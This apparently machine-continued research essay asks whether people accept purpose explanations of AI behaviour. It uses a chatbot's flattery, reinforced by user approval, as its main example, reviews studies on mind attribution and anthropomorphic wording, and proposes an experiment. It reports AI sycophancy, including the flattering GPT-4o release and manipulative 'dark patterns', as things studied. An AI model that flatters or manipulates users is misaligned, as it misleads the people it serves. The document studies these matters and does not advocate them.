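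Reading about a model's training should increase acceptance of the purpose explanation more than reading an equally long description of its internals, because only the description of training shows that approval helped cause the flattery. Reading about the internals should leave acceptance about where it would be with no explanation. If it lowers acceptance, people are treating any sufficient mechanism as a rival to the purpose, as Heussen's participants may have done with artifacts. Another group should read that the flattery was a by-product, for example of training that rewarded only politeness. If this group accepts the purpose explanation as often as people who read that approval reinforced the flattery, the causal condition doesn't hold for AI.

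Reading about several habits that training produced in the same way should also increase acceptance of the purpose explanation. Before reading about the flattery, participants might learn that users preferred replies with short paragraphs, then replies with examples, and that both became more common. The experiment could improve on the gopher version by adding an answer that names a real cause unrelated to users' preferences, such as the company's computing power. If acceptance of that answer rises as much as acceptance of the purpose, the extra stories have only made people more willing to agree with any true cause. If neither rises, familiarity with the pattern matters less than the gopher experiment suggested.

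The wording of the question should also affect which answers people accept. More people should accept the answer about approval to "What is the flattery for?" than to "How does the chatbot produce flattery?", and the answer about the model's internals should show the reverse. "How did the chatbot come to flatter people?" should fall in between, because approval is part of that history. If people accept the same answers whichever question they read, the implicit question can't explain why they accept both explanations. If people who read the by-product story accept the approval answer to "What is the flattery for?" even though they know that approval had no part in producing the flattery, they are probably describing what it achieves now, without claiming that this is why the chatbot does it.

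## What have studies of people judging AI systems found?

Researchers have mostly asked people whether an AI system has a mind, how far they trust it, or who is to blame when it causes harm. They have seldom asked what its behaviour is for. Someone can accept that a chatbot's flattery has a function and still deny that the chatbot has a goal or a mind. Learning about the mechanism could weaken a person's belief that the chatbot has a mind without changing their belief that the flattery has a function, so ratings of whether AI systems have minds are only indirect evidence about purpose explanations.

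Some people seem to separate these judgements. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, quote a knowledgeable user who didn't think ChatGPT was explaining anything. The user said it was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation" because people would find those most useful. That is close to Wright's condition, since the answers look like explanations because looking that way is useful to users. But this is one person's remark, and we need experiments to find out how common the view is.

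### Explaining how a language model works

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three short videos based on Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how a language model predicts the next word, the tool video covered what language models are useful for, and the companion video presented them as social partners. In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering or having intentions, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

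| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The overall increase remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. They found no sign that the machine video lowered the ratings.

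The machine video affected people in other ways. Its viewers felt more positively about language models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). In a follow-up with 604 people in August 2025, participants answered eight factual questions after reading answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video gave the same answer as Theta in 57% of those cases, compared with 62% across all groups. So the video seems to have made people slightly more careful with self-contradictory answers, without making them think the model had less of a mind.

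The emotional ratings had little room to fall because they were already close to the bottom of the scale. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room, but the video may have kept them from falling. The narrator introduced a component called attention by asking viewers to complete the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the", suggesting which words they had paid attention to, and adding that attention in language models works similarly. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the model thinks much as people do. A description of the model's internals without this comparison might have lowered the ratings.

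Seeing Theta's answers lowered people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities, an effect the machine video didn't have. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the models after working with Theta gave these capacities 5.41, compared with 5.83 from those who hadn't yet used it. Among those who had watched the tool video, the figures were 4.79 and 5.33. The emotional ratings did not detectably change. So people can lower their opinion of how well a model thinks without changing their view of whether it has beliefs or intentions.

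Goals have no clear place in these ratings. Chen and colleagues put "having intentions" in the group they called emotional, along with free will and self-awareness. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) also separates experience, which includes emotions and consciousness, from intelligence, but it counts planning as part of intelligence. A person might therefore say that a chatbot plans its replies but deny that it intends anything, and an average over many capacities would hide that difference.

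These results fit the prediction that describing a model's internals to people should barely change how much they accept a purpose explanation of it. The studies test this only indirectly, because no participant judged a purpose explanation.

### Describing how it learned

All three videos also described training, but in different words. The machine video covered next-word prediction in pretraining, and the tool video covered how a model picks up statistical patterns in writing. The companion video's narrator said models learn to "understand human experiences" and that conversations and human feedback teach them to show empathy.

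The description of training could have contributed to the companion video's effect, but we can't tell how much, because the same narrator also called language models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend. None of the videos explained a particular habit of a model by saying that people had approved of it. A viewer who learns that a model needed a lot of text has no reason to think that it flatters people because they like flattery.

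People can also learn about a language model's training by role-playing it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) examines how this exercise affects persuasion. It could also help people think about a model's purposes, because someone who played the model and got better scores for flattery would have seen how approval can shape a habit.

### Naming the company or describing the system as a person

Critics often worry that describing AI systems in human terms misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 American adults, who read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the language-model text stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other had "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

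Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests help, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues tested whether the results fitted better with the wording having an effect or having none. When they combined the two technologies, the results favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive for the other. Another 97 people became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society after reading alarming articles about it, so a single reading can change opinions.

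The texts about recommendation systems also come close to testing the effect of mentioning a designer, although Hou and colleagues didn't plan such a test. In the human-like version, "smart engines" make predictions and influence what people buy. In the plain version, companies use the systems to do these things, so readers learn that somebody has a purpose. If knowing this affected how people assign responsibility, readers of the plain version should have shifted blame from the AI system to its developers, but the results favoured no such shift.

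This is weak evidence about designers, though. Participants judged responsibility in unrelated cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. They also had to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility, without ties. Even the alarming articles didn't change how responsible people thought developers were, which suggests that this measure is hard to change with a short text.

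Responsibility also differs from purpose. Someone might blame OpenAI for the flattering version of GPT-4o because it launched the model, while accepting that nobody there wanted the flattery. Studies have therefore barely tested the prediction that people will accept a purpose more readily when they know the developers intended it.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examines how users respond to "dark patterns", features that manipulate them. Participants speculated about the technical design and also attributed intentions, goals or social motives to the model. They seem to have accepted both a mechanism and a goal, but the finding doesn't show how often the same person gave both explanations for the same behaviour. According to the paper, these explanations affect whether users blame the model, its designers or themselves.

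People also seem to care who chose the means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack banks. In another version, the person gives the instruction and the AI system decides to hack banks. Participants assigned more causality and blame to whoever did the hacking. They may have thought that the AI system had a goal in the second version, but their judgements of blame are not enough to show that they did.

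### Asking why and asking how

Experiments on self-driving cars give the best evidence about the effect of the question's wording. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic, such as a car slowing at a blind corner and stopping for pedestrians. Each person saw seven scenes and was told where the blue car in each scene was going. One instruction was to explain why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal". Another was to "explain how the blue car was influenced in the scenario to take these actions". A third was to suggest changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

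Another 382 people then rated the explanations and judged that answers to the "why" instruction dealt more with the car's goals, desires or intentions than the other answers did. This fits the prediction about wording, but the "why" instruction mentions a goal, so answering it practically requires giving a purpose. A fairer comparison would use "Why did the car stop?" and "How did the car come to stop?". The experiment also measured the explanations people write, which may differ from the ones they would accept.

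Gyevnar and colleagues report that 73% of the 986 explanations contained at least two "explanatory modes", or kinds of information. In Rose and Nichols's experiment, people explaining differences between species combined purposes and causes in at most 20% of their answers. Some of the gap may arise because a traffic scene gives people more to describe. The 73% also isn't a direct count of explanations that combine a purpose with a mechanism. The raters scored mentions of other road users and of the road layout separately, and they also noted comparisons with what might have happened, so an explanation could perhaps count as mixed without mentioning a purpose.

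The mechanisms in these explanations were mostly things around the car, such as a crossing or a parked truck, rather than its software or training. Suppose a car stopped because pedestrians were crossing and in order to let them cross. The first reason is what the car responded to, and the second is what its response achieved. These fit together easily, so the high rate of mixing is little evidence of what would happen if people learned how the car's software works.

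The raters liked explanations better when they saw more about goals in them. This was the best predictor of perceived quality among the features that Gyevnar and colleagues measured. However, the "why" and "how" instructions produced explanations of about the same quality, both slightly better than the answers about changing the scene. If purposes alone made an explanation much better, we would expect "why" to do better than "how". Raters may also be more inclined to see a purpose in an explanation they already like.

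Half of the 54 writers read that the vehicle was a "self-driving car" and the other half that it was a "car". The raters saw about as much purpose in one set of explanations as in the other, and liked both about equally. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people value purposes equally for human drivers and autonomous vehicles. But the questions about whether an explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough always referred to a self-driving car, even when the writer had read "car". So the experiment shows that the writers used purposes about equally for both, but not whether the raters would have judged explanations of a human driver differently.

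### Earlier experiments with robots

Research on robots has often treated mental and mechanical explanations as opposites. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) wrote 34 three-photograph stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical cause, such as a malfunction or calibration, and a mental one, such as a belief or desire.

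A slider like this can't show whether people accept both explanations. Someone who thinks both are true would leave it near the middle, but so would someone who has no idea. The single scale that made discounting look so common in studies of human behaviour has the same flaw. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* also puts mechanical and mental descriptions on one scale, but acknowledges that treating them as opposites is only an assumption.

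The slider also has no option for explanations based on function. For example, a robot might turn its head because engineers programmed it to keep objects in view. This explains the movement by its purpose without attributing a desire to the robot, but a participant who believed it would have to treat it as either mechanical or mental.

Other robot studies suggest that people separate goals from feelings. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations people expected from robots mostly cited perception, desire and thinking, and very few cited feelings or choices. The review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to artificial agents. This need not conflict with the result for self-driving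 cars, because people may describe a machine's behaviour by its goal as readily as they do a person's, yet be less willing to say the machine has intentions.

People who know about AI can still attribute a mind to it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) reports a 2021 study in which both computer-science students specialising in AI and non-experts attributed human-like minds to AI systems that gave explanations. They did so less when the explanations didn't justify the systems' decisions.

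*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that people sometimes hesitate to attribute a mind to a machine but become more willing after thinking about it. Adults judging the sun or earthworms show roughly the opposite pattern, accepting more unsupported purposes when they have to hurry. We therefore can't assume that people attribute goals to AI only because they haven't stopped to think.

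### An experiment on training history

None of the experiments by Chen, Hou, Gyevnar and their colleagues varies only a system's training history. They also don't compare people who have read about one trained habit with those who have read about several, so the prediction about familiar patterns remains untested.

Chen and colleagues' method could test the effect of training more cleanly. Everyone would watch a short video about a flattering chatbot. In one version, approval would have shaped the flattery, and in the other, the flattery would have arisen as a by-product. Half of each group would also learn how the model's parameters produce a flattering reply, while the rest would watch an equally long segment about something irrelevant, such as the building that houses the computers.

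Participants would then answer three separate questions, with no slider between them:

- Does the chatbot flatter people because flattery wins approval?
- Is the chatbot trying to win approval?
- Can the chatbot want or feel anything?

If Wright's condition holds for AI, the training history should strongly affect answers to the first question but needn't affect answers to the third. If learning about the parameters only makes people less likely to attribute goals or feelings to the system, they are giving up the idea of a mind but still accepting the function. If it also makes people who know that approval shaped the habit less likely to accept the function, they are treating the mechanism as competing with the purpose explanation.

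With about 117 people in each of the four groups, as in Chen and colleagues' first study, comparing two groups would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50% to 32%. Testing whether the parameters matter more under one training history than the other would take a larger sample.
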